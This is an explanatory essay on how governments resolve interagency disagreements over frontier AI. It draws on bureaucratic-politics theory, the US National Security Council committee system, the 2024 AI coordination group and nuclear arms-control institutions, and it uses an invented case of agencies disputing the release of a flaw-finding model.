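# How governments settle disagreements between agencies over frontier AI

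## Why agencies disagree about frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments rarely deal with such models through one office. A model that writes software and finds faults in it is an export, a tool for spies, a hazard to hospitals and banks, and a subscription product, and many governments have a separate agency for each of those matters. (An agency here is any government department, ministry, office or service with its own mission, budget and chain of command.) When several agencies have a stake in a decision, they work towards a single government position through an interagency process, which consists of the meetings, papers and rules their officials use to compare what they want and try to reach agreement.

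Much of the disagreement follows from how governments divide their work. Officials answer for the tasks the law gives them, and a harm outside those tasks is usually someone else's responsibility. An agency's budget depends on a legislature or finance ministry continuing to believe that its tasks matter. Agencies also hire people trained for their particular work, and trade economists will notice different things about a model than professional hackers will. Finally, each agency serves or oversees particular outside groups, whose complaints it hears first.

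An agency's position can reflect the interests of the groups it serves, as it did in a German working group on raw materials. Companies called for state help after metal prices rose steeply in the early 2000s, and two industry associations joined the group when ministries set it up in 2007. Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert (2016) interviewed participants for *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?*. The economics ministry, which dealt with the companies, argued for secure supply and industrial jobs, while the environment ministry argued for recycling and environmental protection. A similar concern has arisen over AI in the United States, where some members of Congress have considered moving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, out of the Commerce Department because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported,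 a mission of economic growth can conflict with a priority of safety.

### Bureaucratic politics and the president's table

Political scientists study such conflicts as bureaucratic politics. The best-known statement of the approach is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison argued that treating the United States as one rational actor, which weighs its options and picks the best, leaves out much of what happened.

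Large organisations run on a division of labour and standard procedures, so the options they offer a leader are mostly ones they have already planned for. The people who run them also bargain with each other to protect their budgets, independence and staff morale, an idea summed up in the slogan "where you stand depends upon where you sit." Policy comes out of their compromises, sometimes in a form that none of them wanted.

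Morton Halperin, who directed policy planning staffs at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, brought an insider's knowledge to the same idea. *Bureaucratic Politics* (Allison and Halperin, 1972) presented it as a general model with implications for policy. Halperin's longer treatment, *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (second edition with Clapp), gives many examples of officials manoeuvring against one another. According to the Center for American Progress's summary of that book, agencies and individuals have interests to preserve and promote, and these influence both how officials make policy and how they carry it out.

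The main criticism came quickly, in Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), which argued that the approach treats the president as one bargainer among several, when the president chooses most of the other bargainers and sets the rules. He appoints department heads and can dismiss them. He also decides whose advice he hears. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose post did not entitle him to a role in it. A president can also move tasks between agencies and increase or cut their budgets. Senior officials, moreover, did not reliably take the positions their departments' interests would suggest. Krasner noted that in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense pressed for diplomacy over Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

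Krasner also had the political worry that if the bureaucracy makes the decisions, voters have no reason to punish anyone for them and leaders have a ready excuse.

He conceded that agencies make policy on their own when the president is not paying attention, and that a president short of time may have to choose from the options on offer. He found Allison more convincing on how decisions are carried out. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time, but according to Allison's reconstruction, the Navy did not promptly do it.

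A head of government can probably impose a view on the few frontier AI decisions that reach the top, such as whether to block a famous model. The US disputes of 2026 look like examples of this. Transformer described a contest over two Anthropic models among people the president listened to, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. But most decisions about AI are small, such as a test schedule, a purchase or the wording of a warning to hospitals, and the agencies' own habits and interests probably affect these more.

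### An invented case: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer tells its government that it will release a new model in thirty days. In the developer's own tests, the model found 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a web browser, a server operating system and a program that banks use for payments. Any subscriber will be able to use the model to look for flaws in any software they choose. No law makes clear who, if anyone, can make the developer wait, and five agencies have a view on the release.

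The commerce ministry wants the release to go ahead on day thirty, with whatever testing can be done by then. It is responsible for growth and exports, and the developer's chief executive can call the minister directly. Its analysts think a foreign competitor is about three months behind, so a long delay would lose most of the developer's lead.

The signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, wants the model to itself for as long as possible. An unrepaired flaw in a foreign ministry's software gives the agency a way in, so it would rather some of the 400 flaws stayed secret. It also expects foreign services to use the model the same way once they can get it, but its best evidence for this is classified.

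The civilian cyber defence agency helps hospitals, water companies and similar organisations when intruders get into their networks. Its staff want software makers to be told about every flaw and to fix it before the AI model is released. They ask for a ninety-day delay because software makers are slow to issue fixes and hospitals are even slower to install them. The signals agency also wants a delay, but the two agencies disagree about its purpose. The cyber defence agency also needs companies to trust it with bad news, and they would stop doing so if they learned that flaws were being withheld from software makers.

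The finance ministry worries about the payment program and would quietly give the banks early access, because a public warning might frighten customers into moving their money. It is also uneasy about an open-ended delay, which would hurt investment and tax receipts. It will resist any plan that needs new spending.

The last agency is the consumer regulator, which is independent by statute, so ministers cannot simply tell it what to do. Its lawyers ask what the developer has promised its customers and who pays when a fraudster uses the model to empty somebody's account. They dislike secret arrangements, especially those that protect large banks months before small shops. Most of their powers apply only after someone has been harmed, so they want the terms of release written down and made public.

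### Facts, aims and jurisdiction

The five agencies are having several arguments at once. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, distinguish disagreements over cause and effect, disagreements over goals or the public interest, and conflicts over who gains and who loses. They argue that the procedure negotiators need depends on the kind of disagreement. Between agencies, the three kinds appear as disputes over facts, aims and jurisdiction. Disputes over jurisdiction are largely conflicts over gains and losses, because the agency that wins a task also tends to gain staff, money and standing.

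Some of the argument over the release is about facts, such as whether the model can turn the flaws it finds into working attacks or only point at suspicious code, and how many of the 400 flaws would matter on a properly maintained system. Each agency holds some of the evidence and will be tempted to trust its own. A similar dispute arose during the Cuban missile crisis. The Air Force had classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited air strike would hit them all, and Kennedy's advisers set the option aside. A week later, civilian experts looked again and found that the missiles were not mobile in the relevant sense. Krasner doubted that the mistake decided anything, since Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade, but people outside the agency that produced such a claim clearly need access to the evidence and time to check it. For the model,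 that means a joint test whose method the agencies agree on before they see the results. No test of this model can show when the foreign competitor will release its own, so on that question the agencies should give a range of estimates and explain why they differ.

Agreement on the facts can leave the dispute over aims untouched. Suppose that all five accept that a sixty-day delay would cut the chance of a serious attack from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If L is the loss from such an attack and C is the cost of waiting, the delay is worth having when

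0.06 × L > C,

that is, when the attack would be about seventeen times as bad as the delay. Officials at the commerce ministry might say that it is ten times as bad, and officials at the cyber defence agency twenty. Part of that gap is about money and an economist could narrow it. The rest comes from how heavily each side weighs a closed hospital ward against lost exports, and more testing of the model will not help with that. Somebody has to choose, and it should be somebody who answers for both the hospital and the exports, which usually means the head of government or a person acting in that name. Krasner made the general point in 1972: better management does not settle a conflict over what a society values.

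Agencies may disagree about jurisdiction, including who may tell the developer to wait and who runs the tests. In October 1962 the CIA and the Air Force quarrelled over who should fly the spy planes over western Cuba, after the responsible committee had already approved the flights. Ten days passed between the decision and the photographs. Allison blamed the quarrel, while Krasner attributed five of the days to it and the other five to a failed engine and bad weather. Even a five-day delay was serious, because the flights were looking for nuclear missiles. Both agencies had reasonable arguments, one about the danger of the flights and the other about the quality of the CIA's aircraft, so further study of the aircraft was unlikely to settle the matter. Disputes like this end with a rule, or with a ruling from someone both sides must obey.

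The rule is easier to write early. Scharpf and Mohr cite research finding that technical standards committees agree fairly easily on technologies nobody has introduced yet, but find it extremely hard to agree once competing products are on the market, because everyone then knows who will lose. Agencies are likely to behave similarly. Before a particular model exists, the cyber defence agency and the signals agency can discuss in general terms who should lead on software flaws. Once there are 400 real flaws to deal with, each agency knows what it would give up by letting the other lead.

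Applying the wrong remedy wastes time or does damage. A minister can order the agencies to stop arguing about whether the attacks work, but the order won't change whether they do. A dispute over aims can also be mistaken for a technical one for months, because an official who wants the release delayed can always ask for one more test. Scharpf and Mohr point out that negotiators with something to lose have reason to manipulate information about the likely consequences of each option.

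### Checking for harm, or designing together

How agencies work on a proposal also matters. Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, who studied German federal ministries in the 1970s, found two patterns and gave them names that are still used. In negative coordination, one agency drafts a proposal and the others check only that it doesn't harm them. In positive coordination, the agencies design a joint solution from the start, pooling their knowledge and abilities.

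Negative coordination is cheap, and it protects every agency from an unpleasant surprise. The trouble is how few ideas get through. Scharpf and Mohr give a stylised calculation: if agencies' interests are unrelated and proposals are scattered at random, a proposal that suits its author has a one in two chance of suiting any other agency. With n agencies the chance that all agree is

(1/2)^(n−1),

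which for the five in the invented case is one in sixteen. Real agencies share a government and some aims, so they should do better than that. Still, it is easy to imagine what would happen to a draft from the commerce ministry that proposed release on day thirty after a short test. The signals agency would strike out anything that gave foreigners access, the cyber defence agency would object to the date, the finance ministry would remove the public warning, and what remained might be a letter asking the developer to be careful.

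Vetoes also protect the status quo when outside events make it worse. Scharpf and Mohr note that any agency still better off without a change can then block the adjustment. In the invented case, the developer has set a release date. If the agencies block one another's proposals for thirty days, the developer will release the model on its own terms, which only the commerce ministry wanted.

Positive coordination could produce a plan that none of the five agencies would have drafted alone. Banks, hospitals and the makers of the affected software might get the model first, for forty-five days. The signals agency would help test it, and would have to make its case to a small panel for each flaw it wanted to keep secret. The developer would get a fixed date for general release, which matters a good deal to the commerce ministry, and the regulator would get published terms. But positive coordination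 takes more staff and more trust. To find the best plan, officials have to be open about what they know and what they would accept, yet they can get more for their own agency by keeping quiet. An intelligence agency, for example, gives up its bargaining position if it admits which flaws it already knew about.

Putting people in a working group does not by itself lead to joint design. Radtke and colleagues compared three German inter-ministerial groups, on climate adaptation, raw materials and immigration. The first two worked by negative coordination, in which one ministry led and wrote the drafts while the others protected their own responsibilities. The climate group's plan contained only projects that belonged to single ministries. The immigration group came closer to joint design. The interior and foreign ministries shared the lead, and smaller groups worked on parts of the problem at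 the same time. This is limited evidence, however, because the smaller groups had only begun to meet in the spring of 2015 and had yet to agree on anything difficult.

Combining the two methods may work better than using either alone. Scharpf and Mohr ran computer simulations in which a fairly small coalition designed a solution together, then had to win the consent of everyone outside it, with compensation for those the plan would hurt. This produced relatively high gains for the agencies as a whole while limiting the time and effort spent negotiating. For the model release, the two cyber agencies and the commerce ministry might form the coalition, with the finance ministry and the consumer regulator free to object to the draft. This would be quicker than having all five negotiate together, but nobody writing the first draft would be responsible for considering ordinary customers' losses.

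## Committees that pass disputes upward: the National Security Council system

When American agencies cannot agree on a matter of national security, they take it to a committee of more senior officials. If that committee cannot settle it, the dispute goes to a more senior one, and finally to the president. Officials call this escalation. The committees are part of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

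The U.S. *National Security Act of 1947* created the council. Under the current text, its members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, the director of a White House office for pandemic preparedness, and any other officials the president adds. The council advises the president, who makes the decisions. The Act also provides for a staff with no more than 200 professionals, led by a civilian executive secretary.

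The Act's section on the council does not cover the committees below it or the national security adviser, the presidential aide who runs the system. Presidents settle those matters themselves, usually in a memorandum early in their term (Congressional Research Service, 2017), and they have often changed the design. Eisenhower had a Planning Board and an Operations Coordinating Board. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, these gave way to Kennedy's cabinet-level groups, then to Johnson's Senior Interdepartmental Group, and then to Nixon's much larger structure, which included the Verification Panel on arms control.

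### From a working group to the president

President Trump signed the memorandum for his second term, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), on 20 January 2025. Under it, most work starts in policy coordination committees, where the agencies usually send assistant secretaries. The national security adviser or the homeland security adviser orders each committee's creation after consulting the White House chief of staff. A member of the council's staff chairs the committee and invites the agencies.

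These committees send the levels above them an options paper, which describes and assesses rival courses of action and gives each agency's position on them. The council's staff must gather the facts, assess the costs and risks of each option, and report officials' differences "with accuracy and fidelity". They can also add options that no agency has proposed.

For the invented model that finds software flaws, the paper might list three options: release on day thirty after a short joint test; forty-five days of early access for banks, hospitals and software makers; or a ninety-day delay. Each option would include estimates of its risk and cost, and a few lines from every agency on whether it agrees and why. A good paper would also show whether the remaining disagreement is about facts, aims or jurisdiction.

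The paper then goes to the Deputies Committee, which the principal deputy national security adviser convenes and chairs. Its regular attendees include the seconds-in-command at the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), Justice and Energy. Intelligence and military officials attend without a vote. The deputies check that an issue is ready for decision and can settle some issues themselves. The memorandum has no voting rule for the deputies.

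The national security adviser convenes and chairs the Principals Committee, a cabinet-level body, and sets its agenda. Its members reach consensus when everyone with a vote either supports the same option or formally abstains, and the minutes record each vote. The committee can issue its own policy guidance only with full consensus. If it fails to agree, a single voting member can send the issue to the full council, which the president chairs, by formally refusing to concur. The principals vote separately on whether the president needs to consider the matter, and again one objection is enough to send it up.

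In committees below the president, a majority therefore cannot overrule a department that has a vote. The exception is decisions that a statute or the president has already assigned to one department head, who can make them without sending them to a higher level.

Decisions return to the agencies by a similar route. The national security adviser records the president's decisions and tells the agencies. After the principals meet, the executive secretary circulates the conclusions, the questions left open and the tasks for each agency. The policy coordination committees then manage the work, and the deputies check that the agencies are doing it. A voting member who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to object in writing. If the staff cannot resolve the complaint and issue any corrected record within a week, the member can appeal to the White House chief of staff, whose ruling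 is final.

Council membership matters a good deal for frontier AI because the departments involved do not all have permanent seats. Under the 2025 memorandum, the secretary of commerce is not a member of the council and the deputy secretary does not regularly attend deputies' meetings, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The Department of Homeland Security, which contains the civilian cyber defence agency, attends regularly only when homeland security is on the agenda. The Defense Department, which contains the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence agency, has a permanent seat. The chairs can invite other officials, so Commerce may well be invited when AI comes up.

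### Multiple advocacy and the honest broker

A right to object is of limited use to an agency that lacks the staff or evidence to make its case. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the Stanford political scientist Alexander George (1972) accepted that agencies would fight over policy and proposed that presidents turn the fighting into a balanced debate. A president would make sure that someone argued for each serious option, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and try to catch faults in the process before they affected the choice.

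The scheme has three requirements. The advocates must have roughly equal resources, including information, expertise, analysts and skill in argument. Somebody close to the president, whom George called the custodian, must look after the process. People must also have enough time to make their case and answer one another.

In the invented dispute, the signals intelligence agency would bring classified evidence and hundreds of technical staff, while the consumer regulator would bring a few lawyers. A custodian could get the lawyers security clearances, lend them an analyst, or bring in an outside expert to test the agency's claims. The proposal therefore differs from ordinary bureaucratic bargaining, where the stronger side uses its advantages. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* calls this a "mixed system" because the debate is open but someone at the centre manages it.

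George listed nine ways such a process can malfunction. In one, the advisers settle their differences in private and give the president a unanimous recommendation, so he never learns that they disagreed. In another, nobody speaks for an unpopular option. In a third, only an option's supporters have checked its assumptions. A custodian can look for all of these without having a view on the policy, and George thought it important that the custodian not advocate one. Department heads will distrust a summary of their arguments if its author is also arguing against them.

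A national security adviser who keeps to this discipline is more commonly called an honest broker. That term usually has a narrower meaning than George's "custodian". A broker makes sure that everyone gets a hearing and that the president receives their views undistorted, while a custodian also strengthens the weaker side. The usual model of a broker is Brent Scowcroft, who advised presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush. The 2025 memorandum's rules on fair process in effect put the broker's job in writing, but they do not require anyone to lend the weaker agency an analyst, as a custodian might.

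I. M. Destler, another scholar of foreign policy organisation, doubted that a custodian would have enough influence. George had cited Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant, as someone with a well-defined and limited role, but Destler replied that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than a custodian would need. The objection is serious because a secretary of defense has little reason to accept procedural rulings from an aide without power, while an aide who has influence with the president will probably want to use it on policy as well. Destler admitted that scholars had no good way to measure such influence or to predict whether the role could survive in practice, but he did not think this was a reason to ignore the problem. George responded in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972).

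Thirty years later George and Eric Stern reviewed the evidence in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied the idea unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. The favourable finding deserves some caution because George was assessing his own proposal. For frontier AI, enough time for debate is the condition most likely to be missing. A president can find a custodian and lend analysts to the weaker agencies, but a developer's release date may leave only a few weeks for the argument.

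### Vague papers and slow meetings

The consensus rule gives officials a reason to write vaguely. If every principal votes for the same text, the dispute doesn't have to go to the president, and no one risks losing in front of him. The easiest text to agree on is often one that each department can interpret in its own way. "Release should proceed once appropriate safeguards are in place" would suit all five agencies in the invented case, but they would still disagree about which safeguards were appropriate.

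A Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson examined the council's machinery between 1959 and 1961 and criticised Eisenhower's planning system for papers of this kind. Eisenhower's staff had a partial remedy. When agencies could not agree on a passage, the paper could print their competing versions, known as "splits", which made the disagreement hard to miss and let the council choose between them.

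Delay is harder to deal with because an official can nearly always give an honest reason for it. The 2025 memorandum sets time limits for complaints about the minutes but none for settling the policy dispute itself. Members can propose agenda items, but the chair decides whether to take them. The right to send an issue to the president doesn't help much if the committee never meets to vote on it.

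Even a ladder on which nobody stalls takes time. Suppose that each of the four levels needs a week to read the paper, meet and record a result. A dispute that goes all the way up takes

4 × 7 = 28 days,

which leaves two days before the invented model's release. One postponed meeting would use them up. Delay then acts as a veto on behalf of whoever prefers what happens when nobody decides. Here that is the commerce ministry, since the developer will release the model on day thirty anyway. If the law required government permission for a release, the same postponement would help the agencies that wanted to wait.

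Agencies can cause delays without meaning to. In October 1962, the CIA and the Air Force both wanted spy plane flights to go ahead, but their dispute over the planes still held the flights up.

### The Tower Commission

A president can also bypass the committees. In 1985 and 1986 Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages, and some of the money went to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a marine on the council's staff, said he coordinated both the sales and the diversion. The staff, which exists to advise and coordinate, was running a covert operation.

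Reagan appointed a board of three to investigate: the former senator John Tower, the former secretary of state Edmund Muskie, and Scowcroft. They treated the affair as a case study of how the council worked, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Tower Report More Involved With NSC Than Iran-Contra*. Their February 1987 report criticised the staff for making policy in secret. The board also found that Reagan "did not force his policy to undergo the most critical review" the council could have given it, according to the extract printed in Macmillan's *Exploring American Histories*.

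Scowcroft told reporters that the problem was the people, not the process. He said the structure was sound but nobody had used it, according to a White House news summary held by the Reagan Library (2025). The board's recommendations followed from that diagnosis. According to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *Tower group's recommendations*, the board said Congress should leave the council's basic structure alone and should not require Senate confirmation of the national security adviser. It also recommended that the adviser chair the senior committees.

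The board explained its seemingly mild response to such a serious failure by calling the system "properly the President's creature", according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *NSC Staff Is Faulted for Making Policy in Secret*. If Congress imposed a process a president disliked, he would bypass it with an informal one. This argument is close to Krasner's view of presidential power, and the Iran affair supports it, since Reagan went ahead without a full review by the existing committees. However, Scowcroft had held the adviser's post himself, and the recommendations protected it from the Senate while giving it more control over meetings. He returned to the job in 1989 under President Bush, whose first directive on the council set up the principals and deputies committees in roughly their present form.

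### A smaller council since 2025

The committee system depends heavily on the council's staff, who chair the working-level committees and prepare the papers. Many are detailees, officials on loan from agencies that still employ them. Soon after Trump returned to office, the White House sidelined about 160 detailees while it reviewed staffing. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, became acting national security adviser that spring. The White House then put more than 100 council officials on leave, according to TRT World's *White House said to be revamping National Security Council under Rubio's lead*, which drew on reports by the Associated Press and CNN. CNN later reported that the staff had fallen from about 200 to less than half that number.

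Reuters reported in June 2026 that the president had also shut most of the smaller staff out of key decisions, but that new appointments of Rubio's allies might restore some of the council's influence (*White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, carried by The Straits Times). In August, Slattery (2026) reported in *White House national security official to depart administration* that Andy Baker, a deputy national security adviser, would leave. On 23 September, Curtis (2026) reported on the conservative site Townhall that Rubio formally held the adviser's post while remaining secretary of state (*Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*). The council may also gain work, because the White House announced in November 2026 that its cyber teams would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security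 Council (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*).

Rubio's two jobs are hard to reconcile with the role of honest broker, because he chairs the Principals Committee and also heads the State Department, which argues before it. Henry Kissinger also held both posts, from 1973 to 1975. The arrangement does little harm when the State Department has no strong interest in the result, but it would matter more in a dispute between State and Commerce over which allies may use a frontier model. The 2025 memorandum could help, since it lets the adviser hand the chair to another official at his discretion.

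The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence of the harm a weak council can do. Former officials told CNN that Trump had relied on a few close advisers, with no structured process. They said military planners were left out of the discussions before the war and then had to move forces to the Middle East at short notice. The administration also underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, even though the US military had rehearsed that possibility for years. Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, which relayed CNN's investigation, also included opposing views. Two former officials said a small council can act faster in a crisis, one source doubted that more naval forces could have prevented the closure, and the White House rejected the claims. Most of the critics were anonymous and had left the administration. Their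 account of the missing analysis is plausible, but it can't establish that a fuller process would have changed the president's mind.

### The AI coordination group of 2024

In a memorandum of 24 October 2024, the Biden administration ordered the creation of a separate committee for AI in national security, the AI National Security Coordination Group (White House, 2024). Its members were to be the chief AI officers of eleven bodies: the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and three intelligence agencies inside the Defense Department. The officers from Defense and the national intelligence director's office would co-chair it. Commerce was not on the list, though any agency on the Committee on National Security Systems, an existing body that sets rules for sensitive government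 networks, could send its chief AI officer as a full member.

The group's task was to harmonize the agencies' rules for AI that the government itself used in national security systems. It was to look at how agencies developed, approved, bought, used and evaluated it. The group could work on shared training, data exchange between agencies' systems, faster purchasing, and best practices for spotting espionage and human rights risks in what agencies bought. A subcommittee would deal with hiring. The group would send the national security adviser a joint report every year for at least five years.

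The group gave specialists a place to compare rules, and harder disputes could go up through the council's committees. It had no authority to overrule an agency or to decide when a private developer could release a model, and the memorandum contained no procedure for a disagreement between the group's two chairs. The Deputies Committee was responsible for the more consequential decision, approving a framework of prohibited and high-risk uses.

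The group had to form within 45 days, by 8 December 2024, six weeks before the change of president. The deadline for the hiring subcommittee was 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office. There is little public record of any meetings of the group.

Trump ended the arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, and attributed slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. The public text names no successor to the group, although it provides for a classified annex. It directs the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, in coordination with the president's science and technology adviser.

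Other work under the new memorandum still needs several agencies to agree. The director of national intelligence, the secretary of war and the director of the National Security Agency have 120 days to write a joint strategy on AI risk and security. They must coordinate with three other departments and submit the draft to four White House officials for review. The public text has no rule for settling disagreements.

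## Nuclear arms control, 1958–1972: a separate agency and a shared analysis

In 1958 the United States had to decide whether to stop testing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, and most of the military wanted to keep testing. The State Department had to deal with foreign governments that wanted the tests to end. That year President Eisenhower set up the Committee of Principals to advise him on disarmament, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Its members were the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the director of central intelligence and the president's science adviser.

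More junior officials from the same agencies prepared the papers. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the twelve members of a working group on disarmament policy in April 1958: six from State, two each from Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, one from the CIA and one from the science adviser's staff.

Experts could narrow the argument over nuclear testing but not end it. One technical group agreed that Soviet weapons would improve somewhat during a testing halt, through leaks and espionage, but it did not have time to work out in detail how a halt would affect American weapons. Its members could not agree whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss, according to their report, which the Office of the Historian has published.

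Eisenhower made the main decisions himself, usually after hearing from the committee and the National Security Council. He suspended testing in the autumn of 1958. As the suspension ran out at the end of 1959, the principals went to see him (TIME, *The Atom*, 1960). He then announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice before doing so.

The committee had the right members, but none of them worked on arms control full time. Each was also responsible for a department, a weapons programme, a spy service or all of science policy. In August 1960, Under Secretary of State Douglas Dillon wrote to Eisenhower about establishing a Disarmament Administration inside the State Department, according to the Office of the Historian's list of documents from that year.

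### An agency with one purpose

The U.S. Congress went further with the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961), which created a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). President Kennedy signed it on 26 September 1961. ADST's *Stopping the Madness Through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016), from an oral history project on American diplomacy, traces the law back to Eisenhower's efforts to limit the growing American and Soviet arsenals. The new agency was to carry out research, prepare for international negotiations and manage U.S. participation in them, inform the public, and run any inspection system a treaty might require.

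By law, the agency's director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the secretary of state and the president, an arrangement that the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* calls a "dual hat". But he carried out his main duties, including negotiations, under the secretary's direction. This made his position awkward, because he could tell the president that the secretary was wrong about a treaty and then have to follow the secretary's instructions on it.

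Congress also expected the director to disagree with the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act authorised the president to set up procedures for settling disputes that the agencies could not resolve among themselves. On major matters of policy, these procedures could bring the director's recommendation to the president. The director had a legal right to advise, but the Act did not require the president to create these procedures, and it set no deadline for a decision. He therefore depended on the president for a reliable way to appeal.

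He also depended on other agencies for much of what he needed to know, and ACDA could use their staff and facilities only with their consent. The Act made lending staff easier by providing that officials on loan, including military officers, should not lose status or promotion in their own agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission could let ACDA's people see nuclear secrets once they had passed the necessary checks. Even so, the agency usually had only 200 to 300 staff, very few for a body that had to argue with the Pentagon about missiles.

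The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) took a leading part in preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which opened in November 1969. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation. In March 1969 the White House had ordered a study of possible negotiating positions. ACDA delivered the study, the *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), on 30 May. In the cover note, the agency told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that every member of the steering committee had agreed to the report. The committee included representatives of State, Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission.

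Despite that agreement, the agencies disagreed about what the United States should propose. In the Review Group, a committee of the National Security Council, ACDA and State wanted to start with a comprehensive offer. The Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's international security office preferred a limited one, and that office also wanted to explore Soviet views before offering anything (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*).

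Much of the dispute was about verification, meaning how one side could check that the other was keeping an agreement. At another meeting, the Joint Chiefs' representative, General Royal Allison, objected to a proposal to freeze forces at their existing levels. He said that some of the methods for checking the freeze did not work yet and that some military experts had little confidence in them. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, Kissinger asked whether the objections applied to this proposal or to every proposal, and Allison replied that he meant only this one. The question was a way to find out whether the Joint Chiefs had a technical objection or opposed any agreement.

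### The Verification Panel

Verification became urgent because of the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets a single missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. The United States was already testing MIRVs in 1969. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the warheads inside the missile's nose cone, so a ban on MIRVs would have to stop the flight tests that a new weapon needs.

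Kissinger created a MIRV Panel, which met at least four times between 19 June and 16 July 1969. Its members came from the Pentagon's research directorate, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, ACDA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the National Security Council staff. Frank Perez of the State Department wrote the panel's report with help from the other agencies and summarised it for Kissinger in a covering memorandum, *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*.

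Perez wrote that an effective ban would have to cover tests of every kind of multiple or manoeuvring warhead, the mechanisms that release them, and some of the devices that help them get past defences. Cheating would be easier to spot if the two sides tested only on agreed ranges, announced test times in advance, and kept transmitting telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back during flight. If the Soviet Union finished developing a MIRV before the ban began, the United States would have little hope of learning which missiles carried it without highly intrusive inspections inside the Soviet Union.

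The report had a separate section on the agencies' basic disagreements about whether such a ban could work, so Kissinger could see which parts all the agencies accepted.

In July the administration set up a broader body, the Verification Panel, also chaired by Kissinger. Laurence Lynn of his staff proposed how to run it in a memorandum of 14 July, *First Meeting of Verification Committee* (1969). In the first of two phases, a working group would establish what American intelligence could monitor, then and in future, and how much the government could reveal about a violation without exposing its sources. Lynn wanted the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in this group, and also pressed for the National Security Agency because its experts handled the raw data.

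In the second phase, Defense, the Joint Chiefs, State and ACDA would receive these findings, and each would write a position on whether the monitoring was good enough. Lynn, whom Kissinger had chosen to chair the working group, did not put the CIA on this second list. Nixon had already approved criteria for how strong American nuclear forces needed to be, and any agency that judged the monitoring by some other standard would have to say so. Lynn would then draft a final report for the senior officials to approve.

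The two phases separated disputes over facts from disputes over aims, at least in principle, so an agency could not easily present its dislike of an agreement as a finding about satellites.

Nixon's *Report to the Congress on U.S. Foreign Policy* similarly said that the panel's purpose was to establish the data as firmly as possible, "not to induce agreement on policy views". Nixon added that the panel had helped resolve many disagreements that might otherwise have been intractable, though he was praising his own system.

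The panel analysed possible limits weapon by weapon. For each limit, it asked how American and Soviet programmes would be affected and what strategic situation would result. It then considered whether the United States could detect a violation and respond in time to protect itself. The government called the results "building blocks", which officials could combine into different negotiating packages. Nixon's *Second Annual Report to the Congress on United States Foreign Policy* (1971) describes this work in its chapter on *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*.

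A made-up example shows why this saves work. Suppose there are five kinds of weapon and three possible limits on each. The number of complete packages is

3⁵ = 243,

but officials have only 5 × 3 = 15 separate limits to study. When the other side proposes an unexpected combination, they already have most of the analysis. They do still have to check how the parts affect one another. A limit on defensive missiles, for instance, changes how many attacking warheads each side thinks it needs.

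Kissinger explained the political advantage at a meeting on 31 October 1969. He said that in earlier arms control talks, when a Soviet proposal did not resemble the American one, US officials had to bargain among themselves again. The aim now was "to avoid renegotiating with ourselves", according to the White House's *Verification Panel Meeting, October 31, 1969* (1969).

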